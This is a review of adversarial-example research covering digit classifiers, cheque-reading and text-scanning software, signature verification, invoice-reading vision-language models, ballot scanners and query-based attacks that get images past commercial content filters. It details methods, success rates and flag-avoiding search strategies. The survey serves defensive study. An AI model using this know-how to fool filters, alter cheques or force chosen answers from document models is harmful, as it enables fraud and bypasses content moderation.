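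Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Adversarial ink*, hid their changes inside the strokes of grey digits. They limited the change to each pixel in proportion to its original value. A blank pixel has a value of zero, so it cannot change, and the altered digit looks as if someone wrote it with a blotchy pen. Since the attack cannot add ink to the background, it causes some mistakes more easily than others. For 63 percent of the 9s, 4 was the wrong answer that required the smallest change, probably because a 9 with a gap in the top of its loop resembles a common way of writing 4.

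Beerens and Higham tested the attack on networks with 97 and 99 percent accuracy and found most images about equally vulnerable on both. It worked equally well as a black-box attack, in which they estimated the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and watching the outputs. Each estimate takes 785 queries and the attack makes 30 estimates, so altering one digit towards one target takes about 23,500 queries. The outputs must also be precise enough to show tiny changes. Binarisation would remove most of the shading. Beerens and Higham left attacks on cheques to future work.

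### Adversarial training and its blind spots

Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training of a small MNIST network, mainly to make it more accurate on ordinary digits. Mądry and colleagues turned adversarial training into a defence with a precise goal. They looked for the weights *θ* that solve

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* of *J*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ].

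The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation within the budget that increases the network's error the most on a given image. The outer part is the defender's problem of choosing weights that keep this worst-case error small on average. In practice, each training step uses projected gradient descent to attack the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network reads the attacked images better.

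An ordinary network of the same design read 99.2 percent of unaltered test digits correctly, but only 6.4 percent after a one-step attack with a budget of 0.3. The adversarially trained network read 98.8 percent of unaltered digits correctly and 95.6 percent after a one-step attack. Its accuracy fell to 93.2 percent against 40 steps of projected gradient descent, and to 89.3 percent when the attack took 100 steps and tried 20 starting points for each image. Measured accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit, which a better search for adversarial examples may lower.

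The strength of the training attack matters too. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit network on one-step perturbations of up to 0.15 per pixel, then attacked it with perturbations of 0.3. Attacks using the network's own gradients succeeded on 10.12 percent of the digits, while examples from a surrogate network succeeded on 38.54 percent, despite requiring less information about the target. The difference was due to gradient masking. Training had flattened the network's response close to the training images, so its gradients no longer led to the adversarial examples, though these still existed. The surrogate had not had this training, and its gradients still led to them.

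When they trained with the full 0.3, the surrogate attack succeeded on only 1.31 percent. But Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large one-step perturbations have no resistance to projected gradient descent. They also found that network size matters, since small networks trained against this stronger attack labeled every image as the same digit.

*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the same training failed at budgets above 0.3. No method can work above 0.5, because the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey.

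Mądry and colleagues trained a network to withstand one kind of change, in which each pixel's value may shift by a limited amount. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked that network with this kind of change and with others. The table gives the percentage of test digits that each model still read correctly after the most effective of their attacks.

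| Model | No attack | Every pixel shifts by up to 0.3 | Total change (L2) up to 1.5 | Up to 12 pixels change freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1 | 0 | 8 | 19 |
| Ordinary network with binarised input | 98.5 | 64 | 3 | 38 |
| Adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 98.8 | 88 | 35 | 0 |
| Schott and colleagues' model | 99.0 | 8 | 80 | 78 |
| Schott and colleagues' model with binarised input | 99.0 | 77 | 39 | 82 |

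The adversarially trained network did best against the type of change it was trained on and worst against changes to a few pixels. Changing 4 pixels was enough to fool it on half of the digits, compared with 9 for the ordinary network. This is probably because nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white. A network can withstand shifts of 0.3 by effectively rounding each pixel to black or white, whichever is nearer, but rounding does not help when an attacker turns a black pixel white. Binarising an ordinary network's input gives much of the same protection without special training.

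Schott and colleagues also corrected an earlier measurement by Mądry and colleagues, who had found their network fairly resistant to changes measured by total size. In that measurement, the smallest perturbations that fooled the network had a median size of more than 5. Using an attack that relies only on the network's final label, and so cannot be misled by gradients, Schott and colleagues found perturbations with a median size of 1.4.

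Unlike an ordinary classifier, their own model learns a separate generator for each digit, a network that can draw many versions of that digit. To read an image, the model searches for the best drawing of it that each of the ten generators can make, then picks the digit whose generator explains the image best. Fooling it usually means making the image look more like another digit, and many of its adversarial examples do look ambiguous to people. The method is slow because each generator tries 8,000 random drawings before refining the best one. It also reached only 54 percent accuracy in a first trial on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

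The results for 12 pixels may overstate the robustness of all five models. Schott and colleagues relied mainly on the Pointwise attack for this test, and Balkanski and colleagues later showed that their own attack, SCAR, needs fewer flips. Pointwise needed a median of 11 changed pixels against the ordinary network with binarised input, while the basic version of SCAR fooled a similar network on 80 percent of images with 7 or fewer.

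### What a proof can guarantee

Certified robustness covers every perturbation up to a given size, including those no one has tried. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues described a simple way to certify it. Each layer of a network can magnify a change in its input by at most some factor, which can be calculated from the layer's weights. Multiplying the factors gives a limit for the whole network, and from this one can work out the most that a perturbation of that size could reduce the correct digit's lead over the other digits. If the lead is larger, no such perturbation can change the answer.

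For an ordinary network, the limit is far too loose to be useful. Szegedy and colleagues calculated the factors for AlexNet, a network for photographs, and the eight they list multiply to about 790,000. In theory, a change too small to see could overturn any answer. Real perturbations have much smaller effects, because no single change produces the worst case in every layer at once. Certified training includes the provable limit in the training goal, so that the network learns weights that allow a useful guarantee.

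Early guarantees for MNIST were small. Schott and colleagues cite a 2017 method by Hein and Andriushchenko that guaranteed resistance to a total change of 0.48 on average, with 99 percent accuracy. For their own model, they calculated an average of 0.69. The second figure is slightly weaker than a strict proof because it assumes that a computer search found each generator's best possible drawing. Both figures date from 2018 or earlier, so they don't show what newer certified training can achieve.

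A total change of 0.69 is enough to shift all 784 pixels by about 6 brightness levels out of 255. But flipping a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1, so the average guarantee does not cover even one flip. The smallest perturbations that fooled the model had a median size of 2.3. For a typical image, the proof doesn't rule out an adversarial change between these two sizes, but the attacks didn't find one. For a system that binarises its input, a more useful certificate would state how many pixels can flip before the answer changes.

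### From single digits to cheques

MNIST suits this kind of research because every group can attack the same images under the same budget. Using the same test showed that a label-only attack outperformed gradient-based attacks on the network of Mądry and colleagues, and that choosing pixels carefully works better than scattering specks. If each group had used its own cheque images, a difference of a few pixels between two methods would be hard to interpret.

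The simplicity of these experiments also makes it risky to assume that their success rates would hold at a bank. An MNIST attacker gives the classifier exact pixel values, while a depositor usually writes on paper that a camera or scanner then captures. If a handwritten digit is 5 millimetres tall, each of the 20 pixels in its MNIST height covers a quarter of a millimetre on paper. A slight blur, a tilt of the phone or a different cut-off between black and white could undo a seven-pixel change, or flip other pixels that the attacker needed to keep unchanged.

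MNIST digits also come separated, while software that reads cheques has to separate the digits itself. A speck added to a cheque may change where the software divides them, which could produce a wrong number the attacker didn't plan, or no valid amount.

SCAR stops as soon as a wrong digit scores higher than the correct one, when the two scores may still be almost equal. A cheque reader with a confidence threshold would reject many such images. An attacker could keep flipping pixels until the wrong digit scored well above the correct one, but this takes more changes and more queries. The surrogate attack also needed hundreds or thousands of labelled answers, which a depositor could collect only with a copy of the software or by making a suspicious number of deposits.

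Finally, MNIST contains no words, so experiments on it cannot show how hard it is to make software misread a cheque's amount in digits and its amount in words as the same wrong sum. They also leave out account histories, deposit limits and customers who check their statements, any of which could expose the fraud after the software has accepted the cheque.

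## Tests on cheque-reading and text-scanning software

An alteration to a paper cheque can fool the reading software only if it survives the scanner or camera. In 2016, two groups tested whether adversarial perturbations survive this step, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions.

### Whether a perturbation survives printing and scanning

Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, simulated the scanning of handwritten digits. They printed an image, scanned it and noted what had changed. Then they imitated those changes on a computer by shifting each digit one pixel sideways, adding a little noise, blurring it slightly, and cropping and resizing it. They tested this simulated scan on 10,000 MNIST digits that they had altered with the fast gradient sign method, all of which their network had misread. After the scan, the network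 read 79.7 percent of them correctly, compared with 97.7 percent of ordinary digits. With binarisation alone instead of the simulated scan, it read 99.2 percent of the altered digits correctly.

They concluded that adversarial examples against text readers are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat". But they made an exception for attackers who submit a digital image directly, for example to change the amount of a deposit into their own account.

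The experiment also favoured the defender, because for each digit it used the smallest perturbation of a given type that fooled the network. A digit altered this slightly lies just past the boundary between the right answer and a wrong one, so almost any disturbance can push it back.

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, on printed images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They printed ordinary and adversarial versions on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light, and used software to crop out the pictures. Each test used about 100 randomly chosen images.

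The researchers compared several attacks. The one-step attack was the fast gradient sign method. The most precise was a targeted attack that took many small steps towards the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The table shows the percentage of images that the network classified correctly, and how often printing and photographing the images undid a successful attack.

| Attack | Budget (levels out of 255) | Adversarial files, correct | Photos of adversarial prints, correct | Photos of ordinary prints, correct | Successful attacks undone |
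|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 16 | 36.3 | 36.4 | 79.8 | 12.5 |
| One step | 2 | 35.3 | 54.5 | 65.7 | 61.1 |
| Many steps, targeted | 16 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| Many steps, targeted | 2 | 20.6 | 68.6 | 71.6 | 82.1 |

The attack that worked best on image files was among the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that many small steps adjust the pixels to one another so finely that a slight blur spoils the effect, while the coarser pattern from a single step survives. The targeted attack lost even more of its successes when the test used only images that had fooled the network with high confidence. In that test, at the larger limit on pixel changes, printing and photographing the images undid 87.5 percent of the successes.

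The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions. Graese and colleagues also simulated capture on 15,000 ImageNet pictures with minimal perturbations, and a network then classified 63 percent of them correctly. This is close to the result with a real camera, which undid 61 percent of one-step attacks at the smallest perturbation size. Much of the difference between the studies therefore seems to come from the size of the perturbation.

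Both sets of results suggest that altering a cheque this way would be difficult. The depositor would need a targeted attack, the type that worked least often after being photographed, and binarisation would mostly remove a shift of 16 grey levels. Neither group tested attacks that flip whole pixels between black and white, which binarisation does not remove.

### Printed text

Software that reads lines of text is harder to attack than software that classifies single digits. Tesseract, a free and widely used text reader, converts a whole line into a string of characters of any length. How it reads each letter depends on the neighbouring letters, so a perturbation that works in one word usually fails when an attacker pastes it into another.

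In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) had full access to Tesseract's network and calculated a new perturbation for every line. They picked 120 pairs of similarly spelled words with opposite meanings, such as "hire" and "fire". Depending on the font, Tesseract output the opposite word for 79 to 97 percent of them. They also changed a date, a length of time and a name in a page-long email. A spelling or grammar check would not catch changes like these, and numbers are especially vulnerable because almost any string of digits is a possible number.

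Attacks were again harder on paper, because Tesseract outputs nothing when an image looks too noisy, and a perturbation strong enough to survive printing and scanning was usually strong enough to trigger this. Song and Shmatikov fooled Tesseract with one printed word, using a perturbation about five times as large as in the digital version. Their digital examples also failed on other text readers. One of these, OCRopus, converts its input to black and white, which removes nearly all of the perturbation.

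Balkanski and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from black-and-white images and flipping pixels. Their attack, SCAR, needed access only to Tesseract's outputs. They tested it on 100 printed four-letter words that a newer version of Tesseract read correctly. Flipping a single pixel was enough to make Tesseract read about half of them as different English words. With one or more flips, SCAR made Tesseract read "cape" as "tape", "full" as "fall" and "hail" as "fail".

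An attack counted as successful only if the output was in the dictionary. Attacks failed on some words, such as "zoom", probably because few other words have similar spellings. Amounts written in figures don't have this protection. The images went straight into the program, so the test does not show whether a one-pixel speck would survive scanning.

### Cheque amounts

MNIST contains only single digits, so Balkanski and colleagues built a reader for whole amounts to test the reading of several digits in a row. They used 5,793 images of numerical amounts, each two to eight digits long, from real cheques at a Uruguayan bank. They trained a network on 2,009 of these images and attacked a random selection of the rest. The network read each amount without first splitting it into digits, and its accuracy would have won a 2014 competition on the same images.

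SCAR worked about as well on these multi-digit amounts as on single digits. The older attack, which flips random pixels, succeeded less than 20 percent of the time because it scattered its flips over all the digits instead of concentrating them on one. Any wrong number counted as a success in these tests, even one smaller than the true amount, and there was no amount in words to check against.

Balkanski and colleagues then licensed cheque-reading software from companies that supply most major US banks and attacked 111 cheques. For 19 of them, or 17.1 percent, the models for the courtesy amount and the legal amount output the same wrong sum, so the attack got past the cross-check. Because the sample is small, the rate for similar cheques could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 25 percent.

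The cross-check makes the attack difficult because each model returns scores only for the few amounts it ranks as most likely. On an unaltered cheque, both models' confidence in the true sum is often so high that no wrong sum appears on both lists for the attacker to target. The attack therefore first used SCAR to lower both models' confidence in the true sum until other candidates appeared. It then chose the wrong sum that both models ranked as most likely, and altered the figures and the words further towards that sum.

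On the cheque for $401, this meant making a handwritten 4 pass for a 7 and the word "four" pass for "seven". Both models read $701 with at least 80 percent confidence. On other cheques the software read $562 as $862, $72 as $92 and $2 as $3. The depositor would gain in each of these cases, but the method produces whichever wrong sum is easiest to reach, which could also be smaller than the true one. Balkanski and colleagues do not report how many of the 19 wrong sums were larger, so the share of cheques on which this attack would have made money may be lower than 17.1 percent.

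A bank may also send a cheque to a person if the software is unsure. Balkanski and colleagues call a success "high confidence" if both models give the wrong sum with at least 50 percent confidence, and they report that 76.5 percent of the successes qualified. No whole number of cheques out of 19 gives that percentage, since 14 would be 73.7 percent and 15 would be 78.9 percent. If the figure is roughly right, the attack produced a confident wrong reading on about 13 percent of the 111 cheques. A bank that required higher confidence would stop more of these attacks.

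These high-confidence successes took an average of 1,615 queries and 12 flipped pixels for the figures, and 8,757 queries and 15 flipped pixels for the words. The words probably needed more queries because a written-out sum is longer and has more pen edges to test. Together, that is more than 10,000 queries for one cheque, and nobody could make that many trial deposits at a bank. The licensed software also displayed the confidence scores that SCAR needs, whereas a bank customer normally learns only whether the bank accepted the cheque and for how much.

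An attacker would therefore need a copy of the software. Balkanski and colleagues note that access is limited and that each query costs a significant amount. With a copy, the low success rate matters much less, because the attacker can try many cheques in private and deposit only those that the copy misreads. This works only if the bank runs the same version with similar settings. A surrogate would be cheaper, but none of these studies tested whether altered cheques transfer from one cheque reader to another, and Song and Shmatikov's examples failed on other text readers, which is discouraging for an attacker.

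The attack would also be difficult on paper. The cheque images were 1,000 pixels wide, and a US personal cheque is about 15 centimetres wide, so each pixel covers about 0.15 millimetres. An attacker would have to place about 27 dots of that size and rely on the camera to capture each one. Balkanski and colleagues gave the image files directly to the software instead of trying this, and pointed out that a depositor could do something similar by replacing the phone's photograph with a prepared image. Graese and colleagues had made the same exception four years earlier. A bank's protection therefore depends partly on whether its app can detect that a file has been substituted for a fresh photograph.

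### Signatures

The account holder signed the $401 cheque, so the depositor does not need to forge a signature. Someone who fills in a stolen cheque must forge one, and a bank may use software to compare it with earlier samples of the account holder's signature.

In *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification*, Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira (2019) attacked signature verification software using four public collections of signatures. The software trains a separate classifier for each person to accept or reject new signatures. When the attacker had full knowledge of the system, the strongest attack caused every genuine signature to be rejected. It also caused the classifiers that used a neural network to accept 95 to 100 percent of forgeries, but this required more noise, which was often visible.

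The difference grew when the attacker knew less. In one test, the attacker had some samples of the victim's signature but had to train a surrogate network on other people's signatures. Attacks on genuine signatures still succeeded up to 64 percent of the time, depending on the method. Skilled imitations were accepted at most 2.3 percent of the time, and signatures by people who had not tried to imitate the victim were never accepted.

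Cleaning the image background also helped, cutting the success rate of the strongest attack on skilled imitations from 100 percent to between 12 and 14 percent, although Hafemann and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew about the cleaning could plan for it. An attacker working on paper can only add ink to a signature, not lighten it. In early trials, this restriction alone increased the noise needed by about half.

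Making software reject a genuine signature is easier than making it accept a forged one, but less profitable. A rejection delays a payment or gives the signer an excuse to disown the cheque later, while a forger can steal money only if the software accepts the forgery.

### Invoices

Some newer invoice-reading systems give a vision-language model a picture of the page and a question, such as what the total is, and the model writes an answer without a separate text reader. Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfeit Answers*, attacked two such models, Pix2Struct and Donut, on 1,000 invoice documents. They had full access to both models and knew exactly which question the models would receive.

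Slightly changing the whole page forced a chosen answer from Pix2Struct nearly every time and from Donut just under 80 percent of the time. Making larger changes to only a small square in one corner still worked nearly every time on Pix2Struct, but less than 20 percent of the time on Donut. Attempts to force chosen answers to two questions at once almost always failed on Donut.

The chosen answers were fixed phrases such as "No Answer". Pintore and colleagues expect the method to work for sums of money too, but they did not test this. Both models were also unreliable on unaltered invoices, scoring 51 and 41 percent on a scale where 100 percent means every answer matches the correct text.

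In *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen Tien and Le (2025) studied systems that do extract the text first. Across six families of models, the most damaging attacks changed whole lines, or combined changes to the pixels, the text and the boxes that mark where the text is. The strongest of these results assume more access than a supplier would have, because a supplier who only sends in a document controls the pixels but does not set the boxes directly.

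Invoices lack one protection that paper cheques have, because the sender usually creates the file and the altered pixels reach the model without passing through a camera. But a dishonest supplier can simply write a larger total, so an adversarial invoice is useful only if a person approves what the page shows while software decides what to pay. Pintore and colleagues have this arrangement in mind when they warn about AI agents that can start payments on their own. A company can protect itself by comparing the software's answer with its own purchase order, which the supplier cannot alter.

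### Ballots

The most thorough recent test on printed paper used ballots. Most US voters fill in a small oval, called a bubble, beside a candidate's name, and a scanner classifies each bubble as marked or empty. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who has broken into a ballot-printing company and prints bubbles that look empty but register as marked. They trained six classifiers for the study, and none came from a real voting machine.

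At first the standard attacks seemed to fail. One network still classified 64 percent of the bubbles correctly when the attacker could change every pixel by any amount, which should have been impossible. The cause was gradient masking, which earlier researchers had seen in networks with defences, although this network had none. Its probabilities were so close to 1 and 0 that they rounded to exactly those values, and the gradient therefore rounded to zero. When Mahmood and colleagues calculated the gradient from the raw scores instead, accuracy fell to zero even when the attacker could change each pixel by at most 4 levels out of 255.

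They then printed 500 altered blank bubbles on a laser printer and scanned them. The printer imitates grey with patterns of black dots, which destroyed much of the perturbation. At a budget of 16 levels, which they considered unnoticeable on paper, the attack was still practical against four of the six classifiers. It fooled the simplest one, a weighted sum of pixels, every time. But that classifier also misread about 15 percent of the unaltered blank bubbles after printing, so it would be unfit for an election anyway. Results on files did not reliably predict results on paper. A network called Twins failed on nearly every file at the smallest budget but resisted many of the printed bubbles.

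A ballot printer has two advantages over a cheque depositor. One successful design can go on every ballot, because all the bubbles should look the same, and the design does not have to work often. For example, in a race with 10,000 ballots, 4,500 voters might choose candidate A, 4,300 choose candidate B and 1,200 leave the race blank. If every ballot has an altered bubble for B and the scanner reads it as marked 10 percent of the time, B gains 120 votes from the blank ballots. Another 450 ballots appear to have votes for both candidates, and the scanner returns them to the voters. If 30 percent of those voters resubmit their ballots unchanged, A loses 135 votes, and B wins by 4,420 to 4,365.

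These assumptions follow Mahmood and colleagues, who took the rate of blank votes from state legislative races in Nevada. The attack would do little in a presidential race, where few voters leave their choice blank. It would also leave traces. In the example, 315 voters ask for a new ballot because the machine registered a mark they did not make. The paper ballots still show what each voter chose, so an audit comparing a sample of them with the machine count can reveal that the result is wrong, although it may not show why.

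### Who bears the loss

If a bank credits $701 for the $401 cheque, the extra $300 comes at first from the account of the person who wrote it. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law on which US states base their rules for cheques, the writer's bank may charge the account only for the original sum. A bank that converts a cheque's amount into machine-readable form is also liable to the writer's bank for any mistake. The loss therefore tends to fall on the bank that accepted the deposit, which can try to recover it from the depositor but may fail if the depositor has emptied the account. A writer who never checks the statement may bear the loss instead.

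Cheque fraud of all kinds cost US banks more than $1.3 billion in 2018, according to an American Bankers Association survey cited by Balkanski and colleagues. This shows how much money criminals can make from cheques, but not how much more they could make with adversarial examples. Few such attacks have been reported, and criminals have simpler methods.

An ordinary forger changes the sum in ink, or makes a new cheque with the victim's account details. This requires no copy of the bank's software and no queries to it, and it can produate almost any sum, whereas an adversarial example is limited to sums that look similar to the true one. A good forgery also passes human review, but an employee who looks at an adversarial cheque that the software read as $701 sees $401 and corrects the error. Being able to send the bank a prepared image helps the ordinary forger just as much, since the image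 can show a larger sum.

The one advantage of an adversarial cheque is that it gives the depositor an excuse. A person reading the cheque sees the true sum, so the wrong credit looks like an ordinary error by the bank's software. That excuse is plausible for one or two cheques. Someone who had paid for a copy of the software would need many more to recover the cost, and a bank can easily find a run of reading errors in its records that all favour the same customer.

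## Experiments with computed noise on image filters

Changes to a cheque have to survive a camera and binarisation, but a spammer's picture can reach the filter as a file with all its colours. An attack that combines many tiny changes can therefore use hundreds of thousands of colour values. The spammer usually lacks the gradient because the filter's weights are on the website's servers. Researchers have estimated the gradient from the filter's outputs, computed it on surrogate models, or attacked filters whose weights anyone can download.

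### Estimating a gradient from scores

Anyone who can see a filter's score can estimate the gradient one value at a time, much as Beerens and Higham did with digits, by making the value slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and comparing the two scores. If *s*(*x*) is the score for image *x*, *h* is a small step and *eᵢ* is an image that is zero everywhere except for a 1 at value *i*, the estimate is

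*gᵢ* ≈ [*s*(*x* + *heᵢ*) − *s*(*x* − *heᵢ*)] / 2*h*.

If a picture's "drugs" score is 0.902 when a pixel value is brightened and 0.898 when it is darkened, the attacker should darken it to lower the score. After measuring every pixel value, the attacker takes a step as in a white-box attack, then measures again.

The difficulty is the number of queries. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so a single estimate takes 393,216 queries, two for each value. *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues, 2018) reduces the number by sorting the values into random groups and shifting each whole group at once. Every value in a group then gets the same estimate, which is wrong for those that should have moved the other way.

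The loss of precision matters surprisingly little. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, with a budget of 8 levels out of 255, measuring every value separately took 6,144 queries, and a single step then fooled the network on 86.0 percent of images. Measuring values in groups of eight reduced the number of queries to 768 and the success rate to 66.8 percent. When the attack took ten steps and measured again before each, it succeeded on 100 percent of images without groups and 99.0 percent with them, since later steps can correct earlier mistakes.

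*Prior Convictions* (2018) tested how rough a gradient estimate can be and still fool a classifier. Its attack moved a random 20 percent of the values in the right direction and the rest up or down at random, and one step still fooled the classifier on more than 60 percent of images. According to the linear account, this works because the effects of the random 80 percent mostly cancel out, while those of the correct 20 percent add up to about a fifth of the full effect. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the full effect is 388 times that of random noise, so a fifth of it is still about 78 times that of random noise.

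Another approach changes all the pixel values at once. The attacker makes two copies of the picture, adds a random noise pattern to one, subtracts it from the other, and compares their scores. The average of many such patterns, each weighted by the difference in scores, approximates the gradient. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* used this method, which needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier ways of estimating gradients. When Bhagoji and colleagues tested a closely related method on CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 88.0 percent of images with 7,680 queries, while the grouping method succeeded on 99.0 percent with the same number.

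All these methods depend on small differences between scores. When a filter is nearly certain that a picture shows drugs, a change to the picture may lower the "drugs" score only from 0.9999 to 0.9998 while doubling the "safe" score from 0.0001 to 0.0002. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore used the logarithms of the scores, in which a doubling counts equally at any score. If the filter rounds its scores to two decimal places, both "safe" scores become 0.00 and the signal disappears. When they rounded the scores of their own test models this way, no version of the attack they tried succeeded more than 28 percent of the time. Larger steps recovered some of the signal, and rounding also makes the scores less useful to honest customers.

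### Early attacks on commercial filters

Bhagoji and colleagues tried the grouped attack on two filters that the company Clarifai sold to websites. One detected nudity, and the other sorted pictures into categories such as drugs, gore and safe. Both returned a confidence score for each category.

The best-known example is a photograph of a white drug and a syringe, which the second filter labelled "drug" with a confidence of 1.0. After 197 queries, with no pixel value changed by more than 16 levels out of 255, the filter labelled it "safe" with a confidence of 0.67. The altered picture looks grainy, but a person can still see the syringe. Another picture's label changed from "drugs" to "explicit", which would not have helped a spammer because a website would presumably block that too.

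For the nudity filter, Bhagoji and colleagues collected 30 pictures that they considered clearly unsuitable for work, of which the filter flagged 21. Their first attempt got 16 of the 21 past the filter. They then adjusted the attack for the five failures and got four more through, so the success rate of 95.2 percent includes second attempts. A spammer could also try again. With only 21 pictures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77 to 99 percent. Successful attacks took 228 queries on average.

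Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, tested filters from five companies on 100 pornographic pictures, 100 violent ones and 100 of politicians, which some of the services also flag. They attacked only pictures that a filter had already flagged.

Two of their attacks searched for a perturbation by querying the filter repeatedly. Both began with software that finds the person, or the politician's face, in the picture, because changes there affect the filter most. The first, called pixel search here, tested changes to single pixels in that area, kept those that lowered the filter's score most, and repeated the process. The second, cover and restore, painted over the whole person in the average colour of the background, so that the picture passed the filter, then restored as many of the original pixels as it could while still getting the picture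 past the filter.

The table shows how many of 100 pictures each filter flagged before any attack, the percentage of those flagged pictures that each attack got past the filter, and the median number of queries for a successful attack.

| Filter | Flagged before attack | Pixel search, success | Queries | Cover and restore, success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, pornography | 95 | 34 | 350 | 46 | 1,710 |
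| Baidu, violence | 32 | 100 | 150 | 91 | 780 |
| Baidu, politicians | 45 | 60 | 250 | 82 | 690 |
| Google, pornography | 90 | not tested | – | 78 | 660 |
| Google, violence | 30 | not tested | – | 75 | 540 |
| Alibaba, pornography | 67 | 19 | 618 | 36 | 240 |
| Alibaba, violence | 67 | 72 | 251 | 67 | 780 |
| Alibaba, politicians | 49 | 46 | 101 | 67 | 360 |
| Microsoft Azure, pornography | 54 | 54 | 50 | 80 | 990 |

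Li and colleagues could not use pixel search on Google's filter because it gives its ratings in words. They ran neither attack on Amazon's filter because its free allowance of 5,000 queries a month was too small.

The study's abstract gives a figure of over 90 percent for attacks of this type, but these rates vary much more than that suggests. The filters that caught the most pornography were not always the hardest to fool. Baidu's and Alibaba's pornography filters resisted both attacks better than their violence filters did. Li and colleagues suspect that companies put more effort into the categories their governments care about most.

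Google's filter let 70 of the 100 violent pictures through with no attack (first column), so the attack could add at most 30. Simple edits such as speckled noise, which need no search for the best pixels, also got nearly every flagged picture past the filters, so a spammer in 2019 had little reason to compute adversarial noise.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. Li and colleagues shrank every picture to 224 by 224 pixels and sent it in a format that preserves each pixel exactly, after finding that JPEG compression interfered with their attacks. A website that compresses uploads would probably undo some of these perturbations. Pixel search failed completely when they first smoothed each picture with a median filter, which replaces every pixel with the middle value in its neighbourhood. Cover and restore lost only about 10 percent of its success because it changes whole areas.

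Both studies describe models that companies ran between about 2017 and 2019, and the filters have changed a great deal since. OpenAI's current image filter, for example, uses GPT-4o, a much later model. Alecci and colleagues point out that researchers know much less about how well modern commercial filters resist attack.

### What a flagged upload costs

Bhagoji and colleagues and Li and colleagues counted every query equally. This makes sense for a customer who pays by the query, but not for a spammer who has to upload each attempt to a social network. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this way of counting is misleading. An upload that the filter passes costs almost nothing, while one that it flags can lead to a suspended account. They propose measuring an attack by

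cost = *Q*total × *c*₀ + *Q*flagged × *c*flagged.

Here *Q*total is the total number of queries, and *c*₀ is the small cost of making each one. *Q*flagged is the number of queries that the filter flags, and *c*flagged is the extra cost of each flag. A query counts as flagged whenever the filter flags it, whatever the picture shows. This includes a picture of a puppy that the filter mistakes for pornography, but not a successful adversarial example.

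By this measure, attacks that estimate a gradient from scores do very badly. They start from the forbidden picture and change it a little at a time, so the filter flags nearly every query until the last. A social network is also unlikely to show its users these scores.

Debenedetti and colleagues therefore studied attacks that need only the final decision. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the first of these, which starts from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong and gradually moves it towards the one the attacker wants to use, keeping the classifier's answer wrong at every step. Early versions needed more than 100,000 queries to find a small perturbation reliably. Later ones needed far fewer, but in tests on ordinary photographs, the classifier flagged at least half the queries of every existing attack. This happens because the attacks explore the boundary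 between the two answers, where a random step is about equally likely to land on either side.

The attacker spends much of the exploration finding where the boundary lies along a straight line. For example, a line might run in 100 equal steps from a heavily altered picture that the filter passes to the original picture, which it flags. The filter passes every picture up to step 37 and flags the rest, but the attacker does not know this. The fastest search tries the middle step, then the middle of the half that must contain the boundary, and so on. It tries steps 50, 25, 37, 43, 40 and 38, and the filter flags four of them.

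An attacker who wants to avoid flags can start at the unflagged end and go forward one step at a time. This takes 38 queries, of which the filter flags only the last. A compromise is to go forward in tens until the first flag, at step 40, then return to step 31 and go forward in ones. This takes 12 queries and two flags. With *c*₀ set to 1, the best choice depends on the cost of a flag:

| Search | Queries | Flagged | Total cost if a flag costs 1 | If a flag costs 10 | If a flag costs 1,000 |
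|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 6 | 4 | 10 | 46 | 4,006 |
| Tens, then ones | 12 | 2 | 14 | 32 | 2,012 |
| One step at a time | 38 | 1 | 39 | 48 | 1,038 |

The study's title comes from a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible.

Debenedetti and colleagues built such searches into several attacks and tested one of them, RayS, on a commercial nudity detector. RayS gives every value in the picture a plus or a minus sign and measures how far it must push all of them in those directions before the filter passes the picture. It then flips the signs in one rectangle and keeps the change if a shorter push is now enough. The stealthy version approaches the boundary from the unflagged side and stops early once the new signs prove better.

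For half of the 200 test pictures, the original RayS reduced the perturbation to below 32 levels out of 255 within 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. The stealthy version needed 311 queries, and the detector flagged 79 of them. According to the formula, the stealthy version costs less whenever a flag adds more than about 0.92 times the cost of an ordinary query, which is practically always the case on a social network.

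The detector was harder to fool than the models Debenedetti and colleagues ran themselves. On those models, the stealthy attack got the changes down to 8 brightness levels with 103 to 181 flags. They suspect the image format was responsible for the difference. Real image files store whole brightness levels, so RayS cannot detect an improvement smaller than one level. Changes of 32 levels are noticeable but don't hide what the picture shows.

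Other attacks had a worse trade-off between flags and queries. When Debenedetti and colleagues limited the total change (L2) instead of the largest change to any value, their stealthiest attack reduced flags by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries. They doubt that this attack would be practical against a real site.

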